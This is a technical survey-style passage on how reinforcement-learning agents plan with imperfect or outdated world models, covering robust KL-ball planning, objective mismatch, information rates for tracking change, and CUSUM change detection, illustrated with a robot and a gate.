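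Fresh observations remove some of the accumulated error. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compares a planner that sees only the starting state and then relies on its own predictions with one that observes the result of each step and plans again. Observing raised the success rate from 23% to 30% with five-step plans, and from 36% to 52% with thirty-step plans. Each observation corrects the starting point of the next plan, but the planner still depends on the model for everything after that.

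### Planning for the worst nearby world

An agent that suspects its model is wrong can plan for a whole set of possible worlds. A common choice is a KL ball, the set of all distributions P whose divergence D(P||Q) from the model Q is at most a radius δ. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over the ball. If the true world lies inside the ball, the agent will on average earn at least that value.

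*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses a known result that reduces the search for the worst of the infinitely many distributions in the ball to a search for a single number, λ. The agent multiplies the model's probability for each outcome by e^(−V/λ), where V is the outcome's value, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes bad outcomes more likely. The agent sets λ so that the new distribution's divergence from the model equals the ball's radius.

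Suppose a robot earns 1 if it finds the gate open and 0 if it finds it shut, while a detour earns 0.85 for certain. The robot saw the gate open one step ago, so its model gives the gate an expected value of 0.98. If the gate now has the motor, it changes with probability 0.2, and the divergence is 0.30 nats. A robot that plans for the worst case within that radius multiplies the odds of a shut gate by about 12, values the gate at 0.80 and takes the detour. Compared with trying the gate, the detour gains an average of 0.05 per trip if the motor is there and loses 0.13 if it isn't. The detour is better on average only if the probability of a motor is above 72%, but worst-case planning does not take that probability into account.

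The result therefore depends heavily on the radius. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) suggests setting the radius for each transition according to how many times the agent has observed that transition. For an event with two outcomes and a large number n of observations, a radius of roughly 1.92/n nats includes the true probability 95% of the time. A robot that has watched the gate for 10,000 steps would use a radius of about 0.0002 nats. This protects it from the errors of a limited sample, but not from later changes. The change from the motor is about 1,500 times as large as this radius, and more of the old data would only make the radius smaller. To guard against such changes, the robot needs an estimate of how far the gate's behaviour might have moved since it collected the data.

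Too large a radius also lowers performance. Once δ reaches ln(1/p), where p is the smallest probability above zero in the model, the agent treats the worst possible outcome of every action as certain. For the gate, this happens at 3.9 nats. Kim and Sreenath (2026) point out in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* that some simpler methods do much the same by accident. For example, taking the worst of 100 simulated outcomes amounts to a radius of ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

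Their own method trains a neural network to predict a suitable degree of pessimism for each situation. It also gives the agent more practice in the simulated environments where it does badly. In their experiments, the method coped better with changed dynamics than other robust methods and kept its performance under the original conditions. This shows that robustness need not lower performance under the original conditions in every task, but the trade-off remains in cases like the gate, where the best action in the old world is not the safest one.

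Robust planning can also take more data. In early guarantees for KL balls, the number of samples required grew with e^(1/(1−γ)), which is e¹⁰⁰ at a discount factor γ of 0.99. In 2023, *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*, by Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues, made the requirement independent of the number of states, but it still grew exponentially with the horizon. Later work removed the exponential growth. For radii below 1 nat, Wang, Bastian and colleagues improve on the best previous guarantee by a factor of at least about 1/p or 1/(1 − γ), whichever is smaller. With the gate's figures, that is a factor of 50. For radii below about 0.0001 nats, the agent needs no more samples than for ordinary planning, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. These figures count samples of the world as it was when the agent built its model, so they don't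 include the data needed to find out whether the world has changed.

### Errors that KL divergence misjudges

*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) notes that a KL ball around a model contains only distributions whose possible outcomes are also possible under the model. If a robot's map gives a locked gate probability zero, the robot will not plan for one, whatever finite radius the ball has.

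If a model excludes a possible event, the divergence is infinite, but the resulting loss can be small or large. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down for good, which happens with probability 0.001 per step, and the model excludes breakdowns. The total variation distance is only 0.001, and the model overstates the machine's value by about 9 out of 100. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a case where the loss was much larger. A world model written as a computer program matched the real environment to within a billionth wherever it was tested, but it lacked one rule that the test never triggered. A planner that used the model earned almost none of the available reward. More training on the same data could not have supplied the rule, so the paper recommends testing the model in other situations.

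The direction of the divergence also matters for planning. Most training methods choose the model under which the observed data are most likely, which minimises D(world||model). This penalises a model heavily for ruling out events that happen, but only lightly for giving some probability to events that don't. The imaginary passage through the wall adds only 0.01 nats to D(world||model), whereas D(model||world) is infinite. False opportunities are especially harmful to a planner because it searches for the most rewarding option. In *Mismatched No More* (2021), Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues warn that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong.

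Finally, KL divergence counts errors that affect no decision. If a robot's model has an outdated colour for a gate, every wrong prediction of that colour adds to the divergence but leaves the robot's route unchanged. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) measures such errors in planners that use visual world models to compare 30 possible courses of action. About half of the squared prediction error raised or lowered the predicted costs of all 30 together, so it did not affect the choice among them.

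In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) controlled which parts of the state a model predicted wrongly. Their agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Twelve numbers described the state, and six of them, such as the position of a wandering object, were irrelevant to the task. They added noise to either the relevant or the irrelevant numbers in a perfect model. They measured squared error, which is proportional to KL divergence if the model's predictions have Gaussian noise of a fixed size. Two of the models differed by only 1% in total error, but the agent reached the goal 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other.

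Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with total error, but −0.84 with error in the relevant numbers. The planner rounds positions to the nearest cell, so small position errors did no harm as long as they still rounded to the right cell. Relevant errors did more damage when the planner looked further ahead, as the simulation lemma suggests, while irrelevant errors remained harmless at every depth.

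### Accurate models that lead to worse decisions

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. An agent's model is usually trained for likelihood, but its user wants reward, and improving one need not improve the other. To show this, they adjusted the last layer of a model that an agent used to balance a pole on a moving cart. They changed only about 1% of the model's parameters, aiming to lower the agent's reward without lowering the model's likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood slightly improved. The altered model made a small error at one critical moment, which hardly affected its average accuracy.

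A deliberate attack produced that model, but the same thing happens without one. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compares three trained versions of a world model used to plan a dot's movements between two rooms. For nearby goals, the more accurate versions succeeded more often (94%, 84% and 78%). For distant goals, the most accurate version succeeded 26% of the time and the next 14%, but the least accurate succeeded 80% of the time. With the two more accurate versions, the dot ended up further from distant goals than if it had moved at random. Singh trained each of his own versions only once and tested them on a single simple task, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tasks.

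Wang, Fan and Huang also trained seven models from data. The model with the highest total error succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the model with the lowest. Their own measure, relevant error, was no better a guide to success, because it was also smallest for the 4% model. That model had learned to predict only the relevant numbers, and its forecasts soon drifted into states unlike any in its training data. Another model's training data rarely showed the agent picking up the key, and the model never learned what follows. Its average errors were small, but the agent never reached the goal. The best of the seven was trained with extra weight on the moments when the agent picked up the key or opened the door.

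A language-model agent can become much less accurate at predicting its environment and still succeed at tasks about as often. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reports on agents trained to predict the next observation in text-based environments, some on the true observations and others on observations from the wrong place. Training on the wrong observations lowered prediction accuracy by 15% to 62%, depending on the setting, but changed the rate of success at the first attempt by less than three percentage points.

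Accuracy still helps in many cases. In *ε-WM* (2026), eleven models controlled a simulated robot whose joints could fail, and the more accurate models tended to get more reward, with a rank correlation of 0.75. All eleven used the same planning method on the same task. Under such conditions, average accuracy is a reasonable guide to performance if the models' errors fall in similar places, but a poor one if a model has devoted its capacity to details that the planner never uses.

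### Models trained to preserve values

The simulation lemma treats every misplaced bit of probability as if it moved the agent from the best state to the worst. Rakhsha, Kemertas and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning*, start from an intermediate step of the proof, which is less pessimistic:

|V − V̂| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × max |E_world[V(s′)] − E_model[V(s′)]|

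The right-hand side compares two averages of the true value of the next state, s′. If the averages agree, the model gives the correct value, however large its KL divergence from the world. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's work that, since the limit on the loss is already tight, better results have to come from changing what the model is trained to do.

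Rakhsha and colleagues correct an existing model instead of training a new one. The agent samples the real world to estimate the average value of the next state. It then changes the model as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, so that the model reproduces this average. If the agent used the true value function, the corrected model would give perfect values. Because the agent doesn't know this function, it uses its own earlier estimates, and the remaining error depends on how well a combination of them can match the true function. In the experiments, at most three estimates were enough. An agent with an outdated model can use this method to limit sensing to the few averages on which its plans depend.

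In *Minimax Model Learning*, Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021) use values to train the model. They compare the model's average value for the next state with the value of the state that actually followed, giving more weight to situations that are more common under the new policy than in the old data. Because the right weights and values are unknown, they consider a range of possible ones and choose the model whose largest error across that range is smallest. On the pole-balancing task, this model estimated a policy's value with nearly ten times less error than one trained for likelihood. But a model that is good for evaluating one policy can be bad for finding a better one. In a simpler test, their method did not select the model that would have produced the best plan, because another model estimated the given policy's value more accurately.

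Earlier, Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to training data close to the best course of action. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best course in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys many other remedies.

All of these methods make the model depend on a particular set of goals. *VPFlow* (2026), which plans with imperfect models, treats two predicted states as equivalent if they are equally good for reaching a given goal. For example, a robot that only has to pass a gate can treat a locked gate and a blocked one as the same unless it carries a key. Wang, Fan and Huang tested a change of task using a colour signal that was irrelevant in the first task but showed which of two goals was safe in the second. An agent whose model had noise in that signal succeeded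 97% of the time in the first task but 82% in the second, although the world's dynamics were the same.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a model accurate only along an agent's usual path is often good enough for a single, stable task, but that after a change the agent may have to leave that path. Training on more goals reduces this problem. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, only one model of the world is compatible with the correct values for a rich enough set of goals. A model that preserves all of those values must then predict everything a likelihood-trained model would have to learn, including details that no current task requires.

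## How much information keeping up with change requires

A model stays current only if new information keeps arriving, and the amount needed depends on what the agent does with that information. Coding theorists have calculated how many bits per step it takes to record everything that happens. Learning theorists have asked how many it takes to keep choosing the best action, and control theorists have asked how many it takes to hold a system near a target. All three calculations give 0.14 bits per step for the gate, but their results differ widely in other cases.

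### Recording every change

Suppose a guard keeps the robot informed of the gate's state. The gate's entropy rate of 0.14 bits per step amounts to about 7.1 bits per change. Of these, 5.6 come from the step in which the gate changes, and the other 1.4 come from the 49 or so steps in which it doesn't, because each of those was slightly uncertain too.

If the guard writes down the gate's state for 1,000 steps, the log has 1,000 binary digits. A good code can compress the finished log to about 141 digits on average, for example by listing the gaps between changes. But the robot cannot wait for the finished log. If it needs an answer at every step, each answer takes at least one whole digit, although an answer carries only 0.14 bits of information on average.

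The figure of 0.14 also assumes that the probability of change stays at 0.02 and that the robot knows it. Suppose instead that somebody switches a motor on and off without the robot knowing, so that the probability alternates between 0.02 and 0.2. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) analyses how much such changes add to the figure. Its forecaster has k predictors, here one for each probability, and tries to do nearly as well as someone who knew in hindsight which predictor to use when. The standard method is Herbster and Warmuth's Fixed Share, which gives every predictor a weight and forecasts with the weighted average. After each outcome, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave the outcome. It then takes a fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among the predictors, so that no weight becomes too small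 to recover.

If t outcomes divide into m blocks, each with its own best predictor, the extra cost in bits is at most

m log₂ k + (t − 1) [α\* log₂(1/α) + (1 − α\*) log₂(1/(1 − α))]

where α\* = (m − 1)/(t − 1) is the actual frequency of switches. The term m log₂ k pays for saying which predictor applies in each block, and the rest pays for saying when the switches occur. The proof is short. Fixed Share in effect averages over every possible schedule of predictors, and it gives the right schedule a weight of at least (1/k)ᵐ αᵐ⁻¹ (1 − α)ᵗ⁻ᵐ. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence is therefore at least that fraction of what the right schedule assigns, and taking logarithms gives the limit. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, however it arose.

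If somebody switches the motor four times in 10,000 steps and α equals α\*, the limit is 5 bits for the choice of predictors and 51 for the timing, or about 14 bits per switch. A forecaster that kept to 0.02 while the motor was running would lose 0.43 bits per step, or 14 bits in 33 steps. The limit's total of 56 bits is small compared with what the gate itself produces over the 10,000 steps, which is 1,400 bits if the motor is always off and 7,200 if it is always on. As long as the law of change rarely alters, nearly all the information goes into following the gate's state rather than the law.

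If the forecaster guesses α poorly, setting it to 0.02 in this example, the limit rises from 56 bits to 319, and the excess keeps growing in proportion to time. Koolen and de Rooij describe versions that learn α from the data or lower it over time.

The forecaster in this example knew both probabilities in advance. If each change brings an unknown probability, the forecaster has to learn it. György, Linder and Lugosi (2018), in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts*, do this with an estimator by Krichevsky and Trofimov. When the gate has changed c times in n steps, the estimator gives another change a probability of (c + ½)/(n + 1). Over a block of n steps, it loses at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits compared with the best fixed probability. For a block of 2,000 steps, this limit is 6.5 bits, compared with one bit for choosing between two known probabilities. Each change then requires about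 19 bits, 13 of which are still for the timing.

In the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of (C + 1) log n extra bits to handle C changes in n steps. Keeping the number of extra bits low also takes computation, because the forecaster does not know when the latest change happened. The most thorough methods run a separate estimator from every possible starting time, so their computation grows with the square of n. György and colleagues keep fewer starting times, so their method's computation grows only slightly faster than n, and the extra bits increase by no more than a constant factor.

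### Following only the best action

Most agents can do with less than a full record. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among k actions and learns about their rewards from the results. They measure the difficulty of a changing world by the entropy rate of the best action. If H̄ is this rate, then

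average regret per period ≤ √(Γ H̄)

The information ratio in each period is the square of the agent's expected regret divided by the information the agent gains about the best action. Γ is the highest value of this ratio over all periods. A higher Γ means the agent may incur more regret for the same amount of information.

The proof starts from the definition of Γ, which gives Δₜ ≤ √(Γ Gₜ), where Δₜ is the expected regret in period t and Gₜ is the information gained. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the regrets over T periods add up to at most √(Γ T ΣGₜ). The agent cannot gain more information about the sequence of best actions than the sequence contains, so ΣGₜ is at most T H̄. Substituting this bound and dividing by T shows that the average regret per period is at most √(Γ H̄).

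If the best action switches with probability δ per period, and each of the other k − 1 actions is equally likely to take over, then

H̄ = (1 − δ) log(1/(1 − δ)) + δ log((k − 1)/δ)

With two actions and δ = 0.02, keeping up with change requires 0.14 bits, the same as for the gate. With 25 actions, it requires 0.23 bits because the agent also has to find out which of the other 24 has become best.

Most of Min and Russo's results apply to Thompson sampling, a common method that chooses each action with the probability that it is currently the best. Its information ratio is at most 2σ²k in nats, where k is the number of actions and σ measures the spread of the rewards. For two actions and a switch every fifty periods on average, the regret is therefore at most 0.63σ. Min and Russo also construct problems in which the regret of any method is at least σ√(k/τ)/16, where τ is the average time between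 switches. With the same figures, this lower limit is 0.0125σ, a fiftieth of the upper limit. In these problems, the best action is so little better than the others that the agent cannot identify it before the next switch. The theory therefore describes how regret depends on the pace of change more precisely than it describes the size of the regret. Apart from logarithmic factors, both limits are proportional to the square root of the rate of change, so in the hardest problems an environment that changes a quarter as often still causes half the regret.

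Regret can be much lower if a single observation reveals the best choice. Suppose exactly one of two gates is open, and the robot learns which one each time it tries a gate. If the open gate switches with probability 0.02, a robot that always chooses the gate that was open last time fails on 2% of its trips, well below Min and Russo's limit of 22% for problems with this kind of feedback.

Their main example has two actions, or arms. Each arm's average reward is the sum of two fluctuations. One is common to both arms and varies on a time scale of 10 periods, like a change in the mood of all of a website's visitors. The other is specific to each arm and varies on a time scale of 50 periods. In the run they show, both arms' rewards rise and fall constantly, but the best arm changes only five times in 1,000 periods. On average it changes about once every 157 periods, so the entropy rate is at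 most 0.056 bits per period.

Min and Russo simulated Thompson sampling and versions of it that use only the last 10, 50 or 100 observations. They varied both time scales and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Regret depended on how fast the arms changed relative to each other, and hardly on how fast they changed together. The entropy rate predicts this pattern, but the theorem alone would not have established it, because with the example's full reward variance of 3, the theorem's upper limit on regret is 0.68 per period, which is higher than the 0.56 from picking arms at random.

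An agent needs to track only the changes that alter its best action. For example, Min and Russo model a news website using Yahoo data in which an article stayed available for 17.9 hours on average. With 25 articles on offer, a new one appears about every 43 minutes, but the best article to recommend changes only about every 9.7 hours, because most new articles are not the most popular.

Counting changes can also overstate the difficulty. If a gate opens at eight every morning and shuts at six every evening, the best route changes twice a day, but a robot with the timetable and a clock needs no new information. Similarly, Min and Russo describe a system with a known daily pattern, whose best action may change almost every hour but whose entropy rate depends only on the random variation around the pattern.

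### Worlds that change too fast to follow

Suppose the gate changes with probability 0.5 per step, so its last state doesn't help predict the next. As before, an open gate earns the robot 1, a shut one 0 and the detour 0.85. The best action then has an entropy rate of one bit per step. The theorem limits the regret of Thompson sampling to 0.83 per trip, which is useless because even a robot that always chose wrongly would lose only 0.5 on average. But a robot that always takes the detour needs no information about the gate's state, and it loses just 0.075 per trip compared with one that knows the state in advance.

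Min and Russo call such a target satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling on a good enough option. The agent tries to learn a steadier sequence of actions rather than the best action at each moment. The target could be the best sequence with a limited number of switches, or one that switches only when the current action falls short of the best by more than an amount D. A version of Thompson sampling then chooses each action with the probability that it is the target action.

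This leads to a more general limit. Let R(D) be the smallest number of bits per period with which an observer who knows the whole course of events could direct an agent so that it loses at most D. If Γ is an information ratio that the agent can achieve for any such target, the lowest achievable regret is at most

D + √(Γ R(D))

for whichever D makes this smallest. For the fast gate, R(0.075) is zero, so the limit is 0.075. This is also the best that any robot without advance warning can do. An observer could halve the loss by announcing half of the openings at random, which with efficient coding takes at most 0.31 bits per step. Removing the loss completely takes the whole bit. The observer would have to encode long stretches of the future at once, so these figures are a lower limit for a real guard.

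Ordinary Thompson sampling does badly in environments that change quickly because it keeps gathering information that will soon be out of date. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) shows this with two coins, each of which pays a dollar for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and at each step there is a 99% chance that a newly drawn coin replaces it. Tossing the second coin reveals its type, but that coin has usually been replaced before the next toss. Thompson sampling still tosses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time, because it may well be the better one at the moment. It earns an average of at most 75 cents per step, while an agent that always tosses the first coin averages 99 cents.

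Liu and colleagues' predictive sampling gives less weight to information of this kind. At each step, the agent simulates a plausible sequence of future rewards, estimates what each action would earn now given those rewards, and takes the action with the highest estimate. If an action's rewards change slowly, its future rewards provide a lot of information about its present value, so the estimate varies between simulations and the agent sometimes tries the action to learn more. The second coin's future tosses provide almost no information about the coin now in play, so its estimate stays between about 0.49 and 0.51 and the agent always tosses the first coin.

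In Liu and colleagues' simulations, predictive sampling outperformed Thompson sampling in every changing environment they tried. Their theoretical guarantee for predictive sampling grows with √(TΔ), where Δ is the total information that helps to predict future rewards over T steps. Min and Russo point out that in the news example this guarantee grows in proportion to the number of articles k, while their own guarantee for Thompson sampling grows only with √(k log k). Their analysis does not cover predictive sampling, so the guarantees do not show which method is better.

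### Holding a system near its target

A controller needs information at least as fast as its errors grow. Suppose a robot tries to stay on a line, and its distance from the line follows

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + uₜ + vₜ

where u is the robot's correction and v is a random disturbance. If a is 2, every uncorrected error doubles at each step. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in a certain interval. One step later, that interval is |a| times as wide. A message of r bits can tell the controller which of 2ʳ equal parts of the interval contains x, so the uncertainty stays bounded only if 2ʳ exceeds |a|. This gives the data-rate theorem:

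r > log₂|a|

If uncorrected errors double at each step (a = 2), the controller needs more than one bit per step. If a system has several independent ways of moving, the required rate is the sum of log₂ of their growth factors, counting only those in which errors grow without correction.

Staying bounded is a modest aim, since the robot could still wander far from the line. Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, study how many bits a given standard of control requires. They call this the rate-cost function. If the disturbances follow a bell curve with variance s and the aim is a mean squared distance of b from the line, the function is

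R(b) = log₂|a| + ½ log₂(1 + s/(b − s))

or zero if this is negative. With s = 1, it gives these rates in bits per step:

| Mean squared distance | Errors double (a = 2) | Errors halve (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 4.33 | 2.33 |
| 1.1 | 2.73 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 1.79 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 0 |

No information rate can bring the mean squared distance below 1, because the latest disturbance always arrives after the latest correction. Close to that minimum, small improvements take many bits, whereas accepting a mean squared distance of 10 instead of 2 saves less than half a bit. If errors halve by themselves, the robot stays within a mean squared distance of 1.33 without any observations, so it needs information only to do better than that.

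Kostina and Hassibi also describe a scheme that comes within a fraction of a bit of the limit. The sensor sends only the difference between the controller's prediction and the true state, using short codes for common differences and longer ones for rare ones. A stored model saves bandwidth because the sensor doesn't have to send what the controller can already predict. If the model were outdated, the differences would no longer match the code, and the messages would get longer.

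The formula is exact for this simple system and a lower limit for more complicated linear ones. Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, extend the approach to systems in which effects need not be proportional to causes. Let F be the smallest directed information per step, from the system's states to the controller's actions, that keeps the average cost at or below a target. Over n steps, the smallest number of bits per step that a sensor has to send then lies between

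F and F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 + 1/n

If F is 100 bits per step, the upper end of the range is about 109, so F is a good estimate of the true rate. If F is small, the range is too wide to be very useful. For example, if the robot's action must match the gate's state at every step, F is the gate's entropy rate of 0.14 bits, and the upper end is about 4 bits. Sending "open" or "shut" takes one bit per step, the least that a code without delay can use here, so the robot needs about seven times F.

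Atay and colleagues prove the upper limit by showing that a suitable code exists, but they do not provide a practical one. For simple linear systems, earlier methods have a smaller guaranteed overhead, about 1.8 bits instead of at least 3.8, so the new result matters mainly for systems that those methods don't cover. In a numerical example with 50 copies of a small system over four steps, a system that squared its state at each step needed more directed information than a linear one for the same cost.

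Living cells face similar limits when they regulate how many molecules of a substance they contain. Nakahira, Xiao and colleagues (2025) derive one such limit in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in continuous-time control with a biomolecular application* from the capacity of the cell's feedback channel, meaning the most information the channel can carry. If molecules form at random and each decays at a rate that does not depend on their number, the variance of that number equals its mean. To halve the variance by adjusting production, a cell needs a channel that can carry at least 1.4 bits per average molecule lifetime, and to reduce it to a tenth, at least 13 bits. The calculation treats the number of molecules as continuous, which is reasonable only if there are many.

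Nakahira and colleagues also warn that capacity can be too lenient a standard for control. Capacity measures how much a channel can carry over a long time with few errors. If an unstable system receives one wrong message, its error grows exponentially until a correct one arrives, so the chance that an error remains uncorrected has to fall exponentially with time. Two channels with the same capacity can differ in how fast that chance falls, so a channel that is good enough for sending files may not be good enough for balancing a pole.

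### Bits, delay and effort

An average rate also doesn't show when the information is needed. The gate produces 0.03 bits in a step without a change but 5.6 bits in a step with one. A link that carried 0.15 bits per step could keep up with the gate in the long run, but it would take about 38 steps to report a single change. There is a good chance that the gate would change again in that time.

The coding and control results also assume that an observer at the source, like the guard, sees everything and decides what to send. A robot without a guard has to look for itself, and it cannot look only when something has changed. If it drives to a viewpoint at every step, each trip yields an average of 0.14 bits and uses the same energy whether or not the gate has changed. If it goes every ten steps, each trip yields 0.65 bits, because the gate is more likely to have changed since the last look.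 But the robot then learns of changes up to nine steps late and misses any that are reversed between looks.

Most of these calculations also require the agent to know the law by which its world changes. Min and Russo's agent knows every probability in its environment except the current state. They also use a theorem from game theory to prove that, even without this knowledge, some method achieves a similar limit in every environment where the best action switches rarely enough, even if an opponent chooses the environment. Their proof does not provide the method. Fixed Share needs only a list of predictors and a rough switching rate, but it receives every outcome, whereas a robot that stays away from the gate gets no data about it. If someone fits the motor while the robot is away, the robot's estimate of 0.14 bits per step will be too low by a factor of five, and it cannot detect the error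 from its stored model.

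## How quickly an agent can notice that its model is wrong

A robot that keeps watching the gate can find out that somebody has fitted a motor, but it needs time, because the old model allows for a change now and then and the first few changes could be chance. The robot has to balance the risk of raising the alarm too readily, and often discarding a model that is still right, against the risk of waiting too long and continuing to act on one that is wrong. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection.

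*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives an example in which the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of the signal's standard deviation. The change is invisible on a plot of the data, and a good detection rule needed about 500 further observations to detect it.

### A running sum of evidence

The control charts that Shewhart designed for factories judge each measurement by itself, so they are slow to reveal small changes. In 1954 Page proposed adding up the evidence instead. His rule, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), compares the old model with a specific alternative. After each observation x, the agent updates a sum W:

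W ← max(0, W + log₂(new(x)/old(x)))

Here old(x) and new(x) are the probabilities of x under the two models. The agent raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold.

Suppose a corridor has been clear on 90% of days, and the robot watches for a fall to 60%. A blocked day is four times as likely under the new model, so it adds 2 bits to the sum. A clear day subtracts 0.58 bits. While the old model is right, the sum loses an average of D(old||new), or 0.33 bits a day, but it can't fall below zero. After the change, it gains an average of D(new||old), or 0.45 bits a day.

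The threshold controls false alarms. While the old model is right, the average ratio of the new model's probability to the old one's is exactly 1. A run of evidence that starts on any given day therefore has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever favouring the new model by 1,000 to 1. A threshold of log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms. Since the sum climbs at D(new||old) per observation after a change, the detection delay is approximately

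delay ≈ log₂(mean time between false alarms) / D(new||old)

For the corridor this is 10/0.45, or about 22 days. Because of the logarithm, the robot can make false alarms a thousand times rarer by waiting only twice as long. As Veeravalli and Banerjee report, Lorden proved that no rule has a shorter worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare, and Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure.

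A robot that checks the gate at every step would detect the new motor after about 23 steps. The gate is ten times as likely to change state at each step with the motor, so three changes in a row are enough to raise an alarm. If somebody later removes the motor, detecting the removal takes about 45 steps, because a step without a change is only weak evidence that the motor has gone.

### The loss before the alarm

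An agent that predicts with the old model after a change loses D(new||old) bits per observation. Its detection delay is inversely proportional to D. Multiplying the loss per observation by this delay cancels D, so the total loss per change is about the logarithm of the false-alarm interval, whatever the size of the change.

This is because the sum W adds up how much better the new model has predicted than the old one, which is exactly the loss from keeping the old model. The alarm goes off when that loss reaches the threshold. If a gambler betting on the corridor has a loss of 10 bits, their capital is about a thousandth of what it would have been with the new model.

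| | Fall from 0.9 to 0.6 | Fall from 0.9 to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per day (bits) | 0.45 | 0.018 |
| Delay by the formula (days) | 22 | 565 |
| Total loss by the formula (bits) | 10 | 10 |
| Delay with exactly one false alarm per 1,000 days | about 15 | about 140 |
| Total loss in that case (bits) | about 7 | about 2.5 |

The last two rows differ because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. A threshold of 10 bits guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms, but the real average is about 9,000 days for the test for a fall to 0.6 and about 100,000 for the test for a fall to 0.85. Both tests can therefore use lower thresholds, and the second can use a much lower one than the first. The losses are nearly equal when the tests use the same threshold, but the smaller change causes a smaller loss when false alarms are fairly frequent and equally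 common in both tests.

In Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations of a related rule by Shiryaev, the predicted delay was closer to the actual average when false alarms were rarer. When the rule had a 12% chance of a false alarm, the average delay was 6.9 steps, compared with a predicted 10.3. When the chance was about six in a million, the average delay was 27.6 steps, compared with a predicted 30.2.

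The 10 bits are close to the 14 bits per switch that Fixed Share needed to follow the motor. Most of each amount is the logarithm of a long stretch of time, because the change could have happened at many different moments and the agent has to find out which.

### Changes that cost more

To use CUSUM, an agent must specify the new distribution in advance, but it rarely knows what that will be. If the robot watches for a fall to 0.85 but the corridor falls to 0.6, the sum climbs by only 0.18 bits a day. The alarm then takes 54 days, instead of the 22 it would take if the robot were watching for 0.6, and the loss is 24 bits. The opposite mistake is worse, because if the robot watches for a fall to 0.6 and the corridor falls to 0.85, the sum keeps drifting downwards after the change. An alarm then occurs only by chance, and the loss can grow indefinitely.

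An agent that doesn't know the new law can consider every day the change might have started and find the law that best fits the observations since then. Or it can average over possible laws. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, in the limit of rare false alarms, both methods detect a change as fast as CUSUM with a known law. But both methods have to store past observations, or at least those in a long recent window, and go through them again at every step.

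Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*, use a less demanding method and design the test for the least noticeable change that matters. Under their conditions, the test detects a larger change at least as quickly, though it may take longer than a test designed for that change. They applied this to daily COVID-19 cases in two American counties in early 2020, after adding random background cases that averaged one a day. The test was designed to detect an average of two cases a day, with one false alarm allowed per 1,000 days. It raised the alarm within a week of the first marked rise in infections.

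Gradual drift is harder to detect because the observations don't follow a single new distribution. For small shifts, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift cuts the evidence per observation to about a quarter. A drift may therefore go unnoticed for a long time, although it adds little log loss at first.

The loss before the alarm can be very different if it is not measured as log loss. Suppose a carrier has set its prices on the assumption that 10% of trips are blocked, and it pays a penalty of 1 for each blocked trip. If the chance that the corridor is open falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the carrier pays an average of 0.3 extra per trip for the formula's delay of 22 trips, or about 7 in total. If the chance falls only to 0.85, it pays an average of 0.05 extra per trip for 565 trips, or about 28. The larger change does more harm to a robot that only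 has to choose between the corridor and a detour worth 0.8 per trip. At 0.6, the robot loses an average of 0.2 per trip until the alarm. At 0.85, the corridor is still the better choice, so the robot loses nothing by not noticing the change.

### Observing less while all seems well

All these delays are for agents that observe at every step. If observations use a lot of resources and changes are rare, such an agent uses most of those resources before anything has changed. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) reduces these early observations with two thresholds. The agent tracks the probability p that a change has already happened. It observes only while p is at or above the lower threshold, and raises the alarm when p exceeds the upper one.

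When the agent skips an observation, p (the probability that the change has already happened) rises only because the change could have happened in the meantime. If changes have a probability of 0.01 per step, the lower threshold is 0.2 and an observation has just lowered p to 0.1, the agent skips the next 12 observations. In simulations, the rule used up to 70% fewer observations before the change than Shiryaev's rule, which observes at every step, and its detection delay was within 10% of that of Shiryaev's rule.

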